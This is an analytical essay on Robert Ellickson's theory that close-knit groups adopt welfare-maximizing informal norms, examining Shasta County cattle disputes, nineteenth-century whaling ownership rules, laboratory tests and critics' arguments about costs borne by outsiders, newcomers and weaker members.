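# Welfare-Maximizing Norms in Close-Knit Groups and the Treatment of Outsiders

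## What the hypothesis claims and whose welfare it counts

In *Order Without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson proposed a theory of the informal rules that neighbours, colleagues or traders enforce among themselves with praise, gossip and small acts of revenge. He argued that people who know one another and expect to keep dealing with each other tend to settle on rules that make their group as well off as possible, often without help from courts, police or the rest of the state. The book is best known for challenging the view that order comes from government. It also raises a question about outsiders, because a rule that benefits a group can harm people who don't belong to it.

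The theory grew out of fieldwork in Shasta County, a ranching area in northern California, where Ellickson interviewed landowners in 1982 about stray cattle. Under the law there, a rancher in "open range" owes nothing when his animals wander by accident onto a neighbour's unfenced land, while a rancher in "closed range" must pay for any damage they do, even if he wasn't careless. The county's elected board had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945, so a researcher could see whether the liability rule made any difference. Ellickson (1986) reported in *Of Coase and Cattle* that it made none. In both zones almost everyone held that an owner is responsible for what his animals do. A landowner who finds a stray cow telephones its owner, who apologizes and comes to get it. If fetching it is awkward, the cow may stay for months and eat perhaps $10 to $100 worth of the landowner's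 feed, and nobody sends a bill. In most years nobody in the county files a private lawsuit over trespassing livestock. Ellickson met no one there, including lawyers, with a complete working knowledge of the trespass rules.

Ellickson went to Shasta to test the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing, changing who is legally liable will not change how people use their resources, because they will trade their way back to the same arrangement. As the theorem predicts, the quality of the fences was the same whatever the liability rule. But learning and enforcing the law cost more than a stray cow is worth, so the neighbours ignored it and used their own rules instead of bargaining around it. Ellickson's hypothesis is an attempt to predict what such rules will contain.

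### The claim, term by term

By 1991 the claim was that close-knit groups develop and keep norms that "maximize the aggregate welfare that members obtain in their workaday affairs with one another", in the wording of a reader's review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Earlier versions were about wealth. The 1986 article closes with the idea that norms tend to maximize group members' total wealth. Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, then defined this in terms of costs. A norm maximizes wealth if it minimizes the sum of the members' transaction costs (what people spend on finding things out, negotiating and arguing) and deadweight losses (gains that nobody gets because the rule discourages the work or trade that would produce them). The change from wealth to welfare added things that have no price. Every version counts only gains and losses to members.

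Let *M* be the members of the group and *w(i, n)* the welfare that member *i* gets when the group follows norm *n*. Ellickson expects the group to move toward whichever *n* gives the largest sum of *w(i, n)* over everyone in *M*. "Move toward" is the blog reviewer's reading, and it is sensible because ranchers need time to adapt their customs to an invention like barbed wire. It also loosens the claim, because a norm that looks wasteful may be one the group has not yet replaced. Ellickson's whaling evidence makes it pressing to ask whether anyone can test a claim this loose.

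*Norm* can mean what people ordinarily do or what they must do to avoid punishment, an ambiguity that *Norms in Law and Economics*, a survey chapter, credits Ellickson with noticing. His theory needs the second sense, in which norms are informal rules that people other than state officials enforce through social rewards and penalties. If every rancher in a valley drives a pickup, that is only a habit unless others penalize a rancher who drives a sedan. In a passage reproduced by the blogger DBx (2022), Ellickson says that such rules have "no identifiable author, no apparent date of origin". DBx admires the book but dislikes its title, because he considers rules that develop this way to be law too. His objection is about terminology and doesn't affect the hypothesis.

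A group is *close-knit* when "informal power is broadly distributed among group members" and news about how members behave travels easily. *Beastly Neighbors*, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson's 1993 review of the book, adds that members must have believable prospects of using power on each other. This power is reciprocal, meaning that each can reward or punish the other in later dealings. Ellickson imagines three black and three white firefighters from a racially polarized union adrift in a well-stocked lifeboat, and he counts them as close-knit from that moment, whatever they think of each other. His example of a group that is not close-knit is the customers of a singles bar at O'Hare Airport. Group size matters only indirectly, because gossip works better and penalties are easier to impose in a small place. One person can belong to several close-knit groups at once (a church, a workplace,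 a street).

*Workaday affairs* are everyday dealings that take basic rights, such as security of person and property, as already settled. The rules must already forbid murder, theft and enslavement and allow people to own and trade things. Ellickson needs these rights in place because he estimates what people value from their voluntary exchanges, and nobody trades willingly with someone who can simply take their property. The hypothesis therefore does not explain where the basic rights came from or who got them. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, thinks this hides a good deal of law. Who owns which parcel, what a lease covers and what the county may decide are all legal facts, and the neighbourly order of Shasta depends on them.

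Ellickson has neighbours measure *welfare* by what a thing is worth to an ordinary person, as far as market prices and voluntary swaps reveal it. If a rancher forgives a neighbour's share of the fence work because the neighbour minded his house last summer, the swap is a small piece of evidence about what fence work and house-minding are worth. Economists usually work with utility, meaning how well things go for a person by that person's own standards. Ellickson uses a cruder measure because neighbours who judge a quarrel cannot observe either party's utility, and either party may exaggerate it. His measure counts leisure, good health, social status, parenthood and close friendship as well as money, but not the private intensity of anybody's feelings.

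This standard is hard on unusual people, as the reviewer for Astral Codex Ten points out. Suppose a landowner finds trespassing cattle unbearable, or has a patch of grass with sentimental value. When a cow gets in, his utility drops a lot but his welfare drops no more than anyone else's would, so his neighbours will expect him to put up with it. A landowner with a valuable crop is better placed because anyone can see the crop. One Shasta rancher, for example, felt a stronger duty to maintain the fence he shared with a neighbour who grew alfalfa. Between these cases are harms that are real but hard to see, such as the pain that ordinary noise causes someone with a hearing disorder. The reviewer expects people with invisible disabilities to do badly under such a standard, probably rightly. Some members can therefore suffer losses that aren't counted in the group's total welfare, even if nobody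 sets out to treat them unfairly.

### How neighbours would get there

Rural neighbours in Shasta deal with each other over water, controlled burns, fence repairs, social events and the volunteer fire department, and most of them expect to go on doing so far into the future. Ellickson's argument relies heavily on these continuing relationships. Two neighbours who quarrel over a cow will each want something from the other later, which is enough to keep both of them decent if they care enough about the future. Game theorists can state exactly how much they must care.

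Neighbours let most small losses go. Thousands of deer and elk come through the foothills in late winter, jump the barbed wire and eat the grass, so a little missing forage is ordinary, and a rancher whose cow gets out this year expects to find somebody else's on his land before long. When losses between two neighbours run about equally in both directions, ignoring them saves both the trouble of making claims. If one loses more, he keeps a rough mental tally of every kind of dealing between them, so a debt over grass can cancel a debt over water.

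Larry Brennan (a pseudonym, like most of the names in the article) lost six or seven tons of baled hay to the cattle of Frank Ellis, a rancher, and put the damage at $300 to $500. Ellis offered him hay from his own barn, but Brennan declined. He thought he was partly at fault for stacking the bales in an unfenced spot, and he preferred to have Ellis in his debt, since a creditor has some say over what the debtor does next. People in Shasta like to settle such debts in kind. Someone whose goat eats a neighbour's tomatoes helps replant them, and an offer of cash would seem cold.

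When a tally gets too lopsided, the next step is gossip. One resident spread word that a cattleman had been rude when he came to collect his strays, and the cattleman apologised. Gossip usually works on families who have ranched the area for generations, because they worry about the family name. It did not work on Ellis, who cared little what the smallholders or the other big ranchers thought of him. Against people like him, victims drive the animals somewhere the owner will have trouble fetching them, threaten to shoot them, or shoot them. Killing someone's livestock is a crime in California, yet six landowners volunteered that they had made the threat, and Ellickson learned who had actually shot cattle in two cases. One rancher told a senior law enforcement official that he meant to castrate a bull that kept getting in. The official replied that he "would have deaf ears", and the rancher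 says he went ahead. Complaining to county officials ranks as more serious than any of this, followed by informal claims for money and then by going to a lawyer, and neighbours think badly of anyone who starts with the most serious steps.

Much of the enforcement falls to people the offender never harmed, who pass on gossip and become less friendly to the rancher who lets his herd roam. Ellickson's explanation is that they have absorbed the norm and would feel guilty otherwise, or that other people reward them for it. In his example, a young man tackled a pickpocket, and the woman whose wallet he recovered thanked him in a letter to the *New York Times*. But then somebody has to reward her for writing, the editor for printing the letter, and so on. Ellickson's solution is an enforcer who acts on every level at once, or at least a general belief in one. This could be God or a critical mass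 of respected elders. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer admits to filling in gaps in this part of the argument, and it does look like the least developed.

This explains how neighbours can hold each other to a rule, but not why the rule should be the best one available. To judge that, Ellickson compares it with alternatives. In Shasta the owner pays for cattle damage whether or not he was careless. If he paid only when careless, somebody would have to investigate each time. Paying every time means more penalties, but a neighbour can impose one by adjusting a tally in his head, which takes almost no effort, so the stricter rule is less trouble overall. Leaving the loss with the victim would also be worse, because the rancher can prevent the damage more cheaply. Ellickson thinks this was different in the mid-nineteenth century. Cattle roamed everywhere, few people grew crops and barbed wire did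 not appear until 1874, so the lone farmer could have fenced his field for less than the ranchers would have spent on fencing the range. The theory implies that the loss should then have fallen on the farmer.

In *The Irrelevance of Law*, his review of the book for Reason, the economist David Friedman liked it but complained that Ellickson never explains where such norms come from or why they tend to be efficient. The norms look designed, though nobody designed them. Friedman guesses that small groups hit on a useful rule, prosper and attract recruits, and that other groups copy them or merge with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* makes the broader objection that what a norm does for people cannot by itself explain why they have it. Both objections seem fair. Ellickson is best at describing how people are made to keep a rule, through tallies, reputations and retaliation.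 These work among people who already deal with each other, not between strangers.

### What Ellickson sets aside

Ellickson offers the hypothesis as a prediction about what groups do. He warns against reading it as advice, because many groups are not close-knit, people care about things other than total welfare, and cooperation inside a group often harms people outside it. His 1989 article on whalers ends with the remark that a group's norms may harm outsiders more than they benefit members.

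Ellickson also excludes norms whose only purpose is to move wealth from one person to another, such as duties of charity. His measure treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, so handing one over creates nothing and takes a little effort. Read strictly, the hypothesis would leave no room for charity, but charity exists, so he excludes it. He draws on the law-and-economics scholar Mitch Polinsky, who argues that taxes and welfare programmes are usually the cheapest way to help the poor and that most other legal rules should therefore aim at efficiency. Ellickson supposes that people who make norms see it the same way. He predicts that neighbours will not excuse a poor man from watching his cattle or ask a rich man to build more fence because he is rich. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten thinks this prediction fits Shasta but doubts that anybody there reasons like Polinsky. Both judgments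 seem right.

Other scholars have put the limits into the hypothesis itself. Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, gives a version in which efficient norms emerge among well-informed and similarly endowed people whose cooperation produces no negative externalities, that is, no losses for third parties who have no say. These conditions make the claim much easier to defend, but they exclude the groups that people argue about: those with poorer or weaker members and those that harm outsiders.

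### What a group total permits

Suppose ten members of a group follow a norm that gives each of them 6 units of welfare and takes 25 from each of four people outside the group. The members gain 60 and the outsiders lose 100, for a net loss of 40. Ellickson expects the group to maximize its members' total welfare, which leaves out the outsiders' loss, so by his measure the norm is a success. Now suppose a different norm would give each member 5 and hurt nobody. All fourteen people together would be 50 better off, but the members would gain 10 less than under the harmful norm, so the prediction is that they settle on the harmful one.

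A group's total can also hide a member's loss. If nine of ten members each gain 10 from a norm and the tenth loses 40, the group still gains 50, so the norm looks nearly as good as the one in the previous example.

Ellickson's measure differs from the two standard tests economists use to judge whether a change is an improvement. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so. The norm that hurts the four outsiders passes both tests if only members count, but fails both once the outsiders are included, because a gain of 60 cannot make up a loss of 100. The norm that hurts one member fails the Pareto test but passes Kaldor-Hicks, because the other nine could give up 40 of their 90 and share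 the remaining 50. Ellickson's total is closest to Kaldor-Hicks, but it covers only members and values gains and losses at the ordinary person's rate instead of by each person's own valuation.

If all fourteen people could bargain freely, as in Coase's theorem, the norm that hurts outsiders would not last. The four outsiders would pay up to 100 to be rid of it, and the ten members would accept anything over 60. At a price of 80, each member has 8 instead of 6 and each outsider loses 20 instead of 25. But the two sides would have to find each other, agree on a figure and trust each other to keep the deal, which is hard for people who have no other dealings. Members can settle such matters among themselves through the tallies, with no extra effort.

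The norm that leaves one member 40 worse off fits badly with Ellickson's own conditions. If informal power is widely spread, she can make the other nine regret it by no longer helping with the fences, gossiping, or calling in old favours. If each of them gave her 5, she would receive 45, and all ten members would gain 5, with the total still at 50. Where tallies work well, then, a group might turn many Kaldor-Hicks gains into something close to Pareto improvements. But the hypothesis does not require this compensation, because it leaves the total unchanged and Ellickson has set purely redistributive norms aside. If she keeps losing 40 year after year, the most likely explanation is that she has less power than the others.

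A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the group was never close-knit, so the prediction did not apply. This is legitimate, but it narrows the theory, since groups in which nobody is much weaker than anybody else may not be common. The defender can also say that the person who fared badly was never a member. Yngvesson asks who belongs to the group even in Shasta, and the ranchers and their newer neighbours might give different answers. Together, these replies allow almost any awkward case to be excluded from the test, so it matters to settle who the members are before looking at who did well.

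### Three complaints

People who accuse a cooperative group of unfairness may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

The accusation may concern external costs, as with the four people who lose 25 each. They are outsiders in the strict sense that the group's norms affect them but are not shaped by their losses. The members may treat each other admirably, but better relations inside the group will not help the outsiders, and may hurt them if the members get better at the activity that does the damage.

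A complaint about a norm may concern barriers to newcomers. A newcomer deals with the group but lacks the standing of established members, so people may dispute whether her gains and losses count. Suppose that admitting her would make each of the ten residents worse off by 1 and make her better off by 15. Total welfare rises by 5 if she is counted and falls by 10 if she is not. The residents can keep her out and truthfully say that they are maximizing the welfare of the group, because she does not belong to it yet. The complaint may fade as newcomers build up tallies and reputations of their own, but it may persist if the norm exists to keep them from ever starting.

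It may also concern burdens on weaker members. The member who loses 40 undisputedly belongs to the group, and the sum includes her loss, but the others gain more than she loses. She cannot make them compensate her. A measure based on ordinary people may also undercount her loss, in which case it is really more than 40 and her neighbours cannot tell. Ellickson notices a mild form of this in Shasta, where a resident with few animals gains little from a custom of overlooking stray cattle. In exchange, he is allowed to keep count of the strays and eventually do something about them.

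Telling these complaints apart in a real case requires knowing who counts as a member of the group and who decided that, who gains from the norm, who loses, and what recourse the losers have. A Shasta landowner whose hay has been trampled can complain at the general store, call the county supervisor or, as a last resort, use a rifle. Other people can move away, find a court that will hear them, or offer money. Some can do nothing, and a group that wants to maximize its own members' welfare then has no reason to stop harming them.

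## Whalers: rules that served the hunters and costs that fell on others

Crews from New England, Britain and other countries hunted whales in every ocean during the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, far from any court, and two ships often chased the same animal. Ellickson nonetheless counts their captains as a close-knit group. Most sailed from a few small ports where the families knew each other, and Nantucket also supplied captains to foreign fleets (149 Nantucketers had commanded British whaling ships by 1812). Ships that met at sea often stopped for a *gam*, a visit of several hours in which the officers swapped letters, supplies and news of whales, so a captain who cheated could expect others to hear about it. Cheating was still tempting, since a single whale could fetch more than $2,000, about three years' income for an American family later in the century.

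Ellickson describes three customs for deciding who owned a whale that more than one ship had struck. Off Greenland, British crews hunted right whales, which are slow and fairly docile, and followed the rule of *fast-fish, loose-fish*. A crew owned a whale as long as a line joined it to their boat, and anybody could take one that broke free. American crews hunting sperm whales, which swim faster, dive deeper and fight harder, tended to follow *iron-holds-the-whale*. Whoever first sank a harpoon had the claim, even without a line, provided he kept up the chase. In a few places custom split the whale. Around the Galápagos, a crew that attached a sperm whale to a drogue, a float that tired the animal and marked its position, shared it equally with the crew that finally took it. Ellickson thinks these customs maximized the whalers' wealth because each rewarded the crew that did the hardest part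 of the hunt, let others salvage lost whales, and left fairly little to argue about. The line rule was clearer than the harpoon rule, but a crew hunting sperm whales under it would have lost its claim every time the men cut the line to save their boat. Ellickson therefore thinks American whalers accepted some extra disputes in return for better incentives.

### Is the argument circular?

Ellickson admits that a successful prediction would support his hypothesis better than an explanation worked out afterwards. In *The Law of the Whale Hunt*, the historian Robert Deal more bluntly calls the logic circular. On his reading, Ellickson explains why whalers maximize welfare by assuming that they do.

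The charge is about half right. Ellickson judges rules by the sum of transaction costs and deadweight losses, a standard that doesn't depend on what whalers chose, and he uses it to identify rules they should never have adopted. If a whale belonged to whoever held the carcass, a ship could wait beside another crew's kill and haul it off with a stronger line. If it belonged to the crew that killed it, other crews would have little reason to wound a whale or to pick up a dead one that had drifted away. If it belonged to the first crew to lower a boat, crews would launch too early, and a poor crew could shut out a better one. Ellickson finds none of these rules in use. The historian John Bockstoce does report that whalers in the western Arctic agreed to defer to the first boat in the water, though they tended to ignore the agreement when whales were scarce. Ellickson thinks this evidence is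 thin, since it seems to rest on an old man's memory of a voyage he made at fifteen.

Ruling out bad rules is easier than showing that the surviving one is best. The harpoon rule is better than the line rule only if whalers gain more from the extra whales than they lose through the extra arguments, and nobody measured either amount. The main evidence that the gain was larger is that American whalers switched to the harpoon rule, so this part of the reasoning is circular.

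According to Posner, the problem recurs because nobody can directly observe the social benefits that an efficient rule maximizes, so scholars use indirect tests. They ask whether rational people chose the rule in conditions where they could be expected to choose well, whether it would survive competition with other rules, or whether it fits a model of efficient behaviour. Ellickson relies mostly on the third test, which is the easiest to satisfy when the scholar already knows the rule.

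Ellickson's theory fits the whaling rules loosely in places. By his reasoning, whalers might have been wise to use the line rule for right whales and the harpoon rule for sperm whales wherever they met them. Instead, each hunting ground had its own rule. He suggests that separate rules for dozens of species would have been a nuisance, and that crews had to ready their gear before they knew which species they would be chasing. That may well be true, but he could have explained rules based on species even more easily.

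### What captains did when they disagreed

Deal's more basic objection is that the whalers never had the settled rules that Ellickson sets out to explain. All five reported American court cases over whales taken at sea came from the Sea of Okhotsk, north of Japan. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, Deal (2011) examined trial transcripts and depositions from two of them. In *Heppingstone v. Mammen*, which a Hawaiian court decided in 1863, he found nothing resembling a norm in the testimony of the crews and expert witnesses. According to Ellickson, the *Oregon* had badly wounded a whale and was about to lose it when the *Richmond* killed it. The *Richmond* handed over the carcass, and its captain asked for half. The *Oregon*'s captain refused, but the court awarded half to the *Richmond*'s captain.

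*Swift v. Gifford* (1872) made the harpoon rule look universal. The court accepted that the first harpoon to stay in a whale had decided ownership throughout the Nantucket and New Bedford fishery for as long as the oldest captains could remember. But it took this from a written statement that both sides had agreed on, and legal scholars then read the opinion as proof that the fleet had one standard. Ellickson also doubts that the custom was so widespread. According to Deal, most captains compromised case by case, guided by loose maxims and a sense of honourable conduct, and judges who wanted a custom to apply then described one that had never existed at sea.

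The Greenland rule was open to argument too. Deal's *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* describes a dispute in July 1812 involving William Scoresby, a 22-year-old captain from the English port of Whitby. His ship, the *Resolution*, was helping the *John* to chase a whale when the *John*'s harpoon pulled out. Scoresby's men then struck the whale and took it, and they insisted on keeping it because it was theirs under the line rule. Scoresby agreed about the rule but thought that "by the laws of honour" the whale should go to the *John*, whose crew had wounded it first. The captain of the *John* was his father, which probably made the dispute harder. Scoresby's men answered that the *John* had dropped behind and would never have caught the whale, which is an argument from the harpoon rule, where pursuit matters.

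The later writing of Scoresby, an experienced captain, gives Ellickson some support. In an 1820 book he defended the line rule on nearly the same grounds that Ellickson would use. If a crew could keep its claim to a whale that had broken loose, he argued, captains would quarrel over how close the pursuit had to be, other ships would leave the whale alone for fear of a lawsuit, and the fishery would yield less. Scoresby also thought the rule unfair. He would have preferred to let a harpoon mark a whale for later capture, but he thought self-interest kept captains from agreeing to it.

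Deal's accounts differ on whether the whalers' practices were efficient. In the 2011 paper he grants that whalers settled disputes in ways that maximized the group's welfare. In *The Law of the Whale Hunt* he says that nobody can state with any authority whether their practices maximized profits or were even particularly efficient. The second view is safer. Both accounts credit the close-knit community with keeping the peace, which is a large part of what Ellickson wanted to show. They give much less support to the claim that the community arrived at the best rule, because it may not have had a single rule.

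### A whale hunt on computer screens

Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues (2012), in *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property*, tried to provide the advance test that Ellickson's history could not. They paid 144 undergraduates to play a computer game in which each player steered a stick figure and threw lines at white circles worth a dollar each. The players were not told that the circles stood for whales. When *m* players caught the same circle, each received 1/*m*² of its value, so two players got 25 cents each and the other 50 cents was lost.

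A player could buy a plain line for 10 cents or one that stained the circle her own colour for 20 cents. The stain was worth the extra 10 cents only if she thought others would respect her mark after the circle got away, as they would under the harpoon rule. Between rounds the players could chat and send each other money. They hunted in pairs for 13 rounds and in groups of six for another 13.

Six groups hunted slow circles ("right whales"), which a first throw caught 75 per cent of the time, and six hunted fast ones ("sperm whales"), which it caught 25 per cent of the time. Wilson and colleagues expected groups with slow prey to use the line rule more and groups with fast prey to use the harpoon rule more, but they found no significant difference in the use of either rule. All six groups with fast prey mostly followed the line rule, the opposite of the prediction. Only three of the 12 groups,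 all with slow prey, largely stopped spoiling each other's catches. Near the end of the game, those three averaged 1.8 wasteful throws a round, against 8.0 in the other three groups with slow prey.

In each of the three successful groups, someone proposed a rule in the chat ("first tag first serve!") and the others adopted it. One group enforced its rule in a way that resembled enforcement in Shasta. When a player called Green kept taking other people's circles, the rest agreed to steal only from Green, who eventually stopped.

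The researchers then ran 12 more groups and, after the first 13 rounds, sorted the players without telling them. Pairs who had seldom thrown at each other's catches went into "Civil" groups and the worst offenders into "Rude" ones. With slow prey, the Civil groups made about 9 wasteful throws over six rounds and the Rude groups about 29. In five of the six Civil groups, more than 80 per cent of the remaining throws fitted the line rule. After round 26 the prey sped up without warning. Wasteful throws in the Civil groups taken together then began to rise, as Ellickson would expect once the old rule no longer suited the prey, but the change was statistically clear in only three of the six groups.

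But the players did not move to the harpoon rule, whose use stayed flat in the Civil groups and fell in the Rude ones. Wilson and colleagues say the Civil players may have been on their way to a new rule, and 13 rounds is not long. Still, the experiment shows an old rule failing and no new one replacing it, so it supports only half of the hypothesis. It better supports the finding that people already inclined to leave each other's catch alone tend to settle on a workable rule. The researchers infer that real whaling must have weeded out captains who wouldn't cooperate, and they warn that unruly outsiders could upset such a community. If so, the whalers' good order depended partly on who could work as a whaler.

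### Why norms can fail the members

Posner calls a norm inefficient when it keeps a group's members from getting everything they could by acting together. He expects many close-knit groups to have such norms because of information asymmetry, strategic behaviour and moral tradition. Whaling has plausible examples of all three causes.

A Greenland crew raised a flag to show that its line was attached to a whale, and rivals had to presume this was true unless they had convincing evidence otherwise. Even then, information was asymmetric, because the crew could answer that the line still touched the whale somewhere underwater and nobody else could check. The presumption prevented some quarrels, but it also gave a crew that had lost its whale a reason to keep the flag up.

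American whaling began to decline in the 1850s, and the Civil War then damaged it severely. Ellickson suspects that the captains who ended up in court expected few future dealings and decided to take what they could. In two of the five Okhotsk cases both ships came from New Bedford, so the norms were giving way even among neighbours. Efficient customs may depend on people expecting their industry to last.

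Posner's remarks on how norms form suggest why outdated ones survive. A few legislators can meet and replace a statute, but nobody is in charge of changing a norm, which comes from the more or less unconscious reactions of many people. Ellickson wonders whether the line rule would have served whalers better in the Sea of Okhotsk, where most of the whales were bowheads, a fairly passive species. Captains used to sperm whales may have had trouble going back to that rule.

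Posner also sees an advantage in norms because everyone they affect helps to make them by approving or disapproving of what others do. That is a good description of captains judging other captains, but it doesn't cover people whose disapproval never reaches the ship.

### No limit on the catch

None of the customs limited how many whales anyone killed. Ellickson concedes that nineteenth-century whalers depleted their hunting grounds so fast that they had to hunt in ever more remote seas. He also concedes that the customs added to the danger of depletion by helping small clusters of competing hunters cooperate. The legal scholar R. Brent Walton, whose critique Deal summarizes, argues that whale stocks fell throughout the century and that the industry destroyed itself for short-term gain.

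This evidence shows that whales were depleted, but not by how much. Ellickson gives no count of whales, and the clearest sign he and Deal offer is that ships went farther and stayed out longer. Poor catches alone prove little, because even when whales were plentiful a ship might go weeks or months without taking one. The American fleet also shrank, but the war may have contributed to that.

Ellickson argues that whalers might sensibly have done without norms that set quotas or protected young and female whales. One of his two reasons is that informal norms are poorly suited to the task. A quota requires knowledge of how whales breed and a way to monitor catches all over the world, which a trade association or a government could manage better. Whalers who saw the danger of overhunting could reasonably ignore it when making norms, because no norm of theirs would have helped enough to be worth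 the trouble.

This reply is convincing for quotas. A crew whose whale is stolen has every reason to complain about the captain who took it, but a captain who kills one whale too many wrongs nobody in particular and may have no witnesses. The reply is less convincing for a rule against killing calves, which requires no science or counting, though the lack of witnesses would still be a problem. Maine lobstermen do police their fishing territories informally, as Ellickson notes, but a stretch of coast is far easier to guard than an ocean. And if a missing norm can always be excused as too difficult to administer, very few missing norms will count as evidence against the hypothesis.

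His other reply is that a quick kill may have suited the whalers of southern New England, who might have feared that newcomers from the American South, Japan or elsewhere would take whatever they spared. Suppose a whale is worth $2,000 now, and that leaving it to breed would be worth $3,000 to whoever hunts later, after allowing for the wait. If the New Englanders expect to get half of that, restraint is worth $1,500 to them, so killing now leaves them $500 better off and the other hunters $1,500 worse off. Restraint pays the New Englanders only if they expect to take more than two-thirds of the later catch.

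In about 1846 the American fleet had more than 700 ships and the rest of the world had 230, so Americans owned roughly three-quarters of them. With my invented prices, a fleet that expected to keep that share would have gained by holding back. The reply therefore depends on captains fearing ships that had not yet arrived. Ellickson fairly presents this as a possibility, but he offers no evidence that any captain reasoned this way, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

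The reply also narrows the group to whalers centred on southern New England. Earlier, the article describes the whole international whaling community as tight-knit, with norms that apparently bind crews of every nation. If British crews still belong, their share of the loss must be counted, and killing the whales quickly looks much less like maximizing the group's welfare. A defender could say that the feared newcomers never belonged to the group under either definition. Even so, the younger men of New Bedford, who were undoubtedly members, would be left with fewer whales.

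### People outside the trade

Finback whales swim very fast, so late-nineteenth-century whalers off Cape Cod killed them from a distance with bomb-lances. The dead whale sank at once and usually washed ashore some days later, where anyone might find it. By local custom it belonged to the whaler who had shot it, and the finder got a small payment. In *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), a stranger found such a whale on the beach and sold it to a tryworks, a plant that boiled blubber down for oil. The whaler sued the tryworks, and the judge upheld the custom and awarded him damages. The judge reasoned that the trade would otherwise have to stop, because nobody would hunt if "any chance finder" could keep the catch.

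Ellickson admires the custom because it divided the whale roughly according to the work each side put in. He thinks the whalers enforced it through general community ties, even against beachcombers who had no connection with whaling. In this case those ties failed and a court had to step in. The idea also had a basis in colonial law. Plymouth colony had rules in 1688 on what a whaler owed to someone who towed a dead whale ashore, and Long Island laws of the period entitled a finder on the beach to a reward.

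Once a whale was on the sand, the finder would have preferred keeping it to following the custom. But if finders always kept the whales, whalers would stop shooting finbacks and fewer would wash ashore, so he may have gained from the custom over time. The judge also considered it significant that the community had accepted a rule it had an interest in disputing. This is a fairly mild case because the finder got something, lived near the people who made the rule, and could have argued against it in court.

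Arctic peoples were in a much worse position. A footnote in Ellickson's article describes *Aberdeen Arctic Co. v. Sutter* (1862), in which hunters employed by the company, whom Ellickson calls Eskimo, had attached a drogue to a whale in the Greenland fishery before another ship took it. The court sided with the other ship because no line joined the whale to a boat and nobody had proved an exception to the line rule. The company lost the whale, so the case is weak evidence of what its hunters suffered. But it shows that a custom that suited British boats did not protect people who hunted with floats, a method that early New England whalers had learned from Native Americans.

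The larger loss was of food for the coastal peoples of the Arctic, who ate whales. American ships began working the western Arctic after 1848, and every whale a crew boiled down for oil was one that people on shore could no longer catch. Ellickson's article does not estimate that loss, and the whalers' customs explain only part of it. Demand for oil and bone brought the ships north, and nobody owned the living whales or could close the sea to hunters. With worse customs, or none, the crews would have fought more and probably caught less, so the customs may have sped up the killing.

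The three customs also did a little to limit these costs. Letting a second crew salvage a lost carcass meant that fewer whales died for nothing, although crews who wanted as much oil as they could get would hardly have stopped hunting because of it. Whaling crews also killed walruses, which coastal peoples ate, but the customs dealt only with whales, so any hunger that followed from the walrus hunt was caused by the trade, not by the customs. In either case, the people on shore had little influence over the captains, since they took no part in the gams and had no say in a man's reputation in New Bedford.

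## Cattle country: whether newcomers were members

Shasta County's population grew from 78,000 to 116,000 during the 1970s. Many newcomers came from the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, and some bought small plots in the foothills northeast of Redding, where ranchers had let cattle wander for generations. Ellickson counts the ranchers and these newcomers as one close-knit group. If he is right, the customs there should serve their combined interests. Two critics, an anthropologist and a legal scholar, think his own fieldwork shows that the ranchers held most of the power and that the newcomers put up with customs that suited ranchers.

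### The landowners

Ellickson divides the ranchers into traditionalists and modernists. A traditionalist keeps his cattle on his own land in winter and spring. In summer, when the lowland grass dries out, he turns them loose in mountain forest that he leases from the federal government or a timber company. The forest has so little grass that a cow and her calf may need 300 acres, so a herd of 100 can roam over an area the size of San Francisco, and nobody fences land on that scale. When the upland creeks dry up or the weather turns cold, the cattle drift downhill, and some end up on highways or among someone's vegetables.

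Modernists keep their cattle behind fences all year and irrigate their pasture. An irrigated acre can feed a cow and calf for the summer. Modernists tend to be younger than the traditionalists and have more schooling, and they are more active in the Shasta County Cattlemen's Association. Some of them think the traditionalists are primitive. The traditionalists pride themselves on recognizing a cow from half a mile away and consider themselves the real cattlemen.

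Most ranches in the grasslands cover at least several square miles, and about half belong to descendants of families who have been in the county for several generations. Old-timers may describe a family that arrived a generation ago as "people who haven't been here very long". Many of the ranches would sell for $1 million or more but bring in only 1 or 2 per cent of their value in cash each year, and the owners live in plainer houses than those in an average suburb.

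A ranchette is a plot of 5 to 40 acres with a mobile home or an owner-built house on it. Most of the recent arrivals are retirees or younger people from the cities. They may keep a horse or a cow as a hobby, but few earn much from farming. Ranching families helped bring them there, since those short of money for taxes commonly sold a wooded piece of the ranch to a developer. In 24 square miles of foothills near the hamlet of Round Mountain, the number of parcels rose from 61 in 1930 to 295 in 1982.

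Modernists disagree with traditionalists about how to run cattle, but the two groups usually join in opposing any ordinance that would close the range. Yngvesson points out that ranchette owners therefore can't count on the ranchers who dislike loose cattle as much as they do. Few ranchette owners have lived there long enough to rally one another. The ranchers have also dealt for years with county officials, who depend on them for their positions.

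### Who belongs to the group

Ellickson writes about ranchers and ranchette owners as a single group, but Yngvesson finds that he never defines who belongs to it. It could be the traditionalists, all the ranchers, or everyone who deals with stray cattle, including county officials. At times he seems to include even motorists who hit cows on the highway. A close-knit group depends on news spreading easily, so he needs to show who hears what from whom. But she says his evidence on gossip is mostly people's own remarks about how much everyone gossips.

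Yngvesson reads Ellickson's evidence as describing a ranking. Established families are at the top, admired for their restraint. Below them are people whom the locals describe as "not aware of the natural working order". Residents told Ellickson that those who feuded openly were "bad apples" or "odd ducks", and he treats their quarrels as departures from custom. Yngvesson thinks the quarrels were about what the custom should be. Traditionalists were defending a way of life that depended on open range, and modernists and newcomers were contesting it.

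Yngvesson also doubts that a lack of complaints shows that people accept the custom. Neighbours in Shasta are expected to absorb small losses. But a ranchette owner in open range who had no adequate fence usually had no legal claim either, a lawsuit could cost more than the grass was worth, and she expects that a criminal court would have dismissed the matter as trivial. Such an owner would keep quiet whether he accepted the custom or resented it. This is her best point. Silence among ranchers is easy to explain, because everybody's cattle stray sooner or later, but a retired couple with no cattle only ever lose by the arrangement, so Ellickson needs other evidence that they agreed to it.

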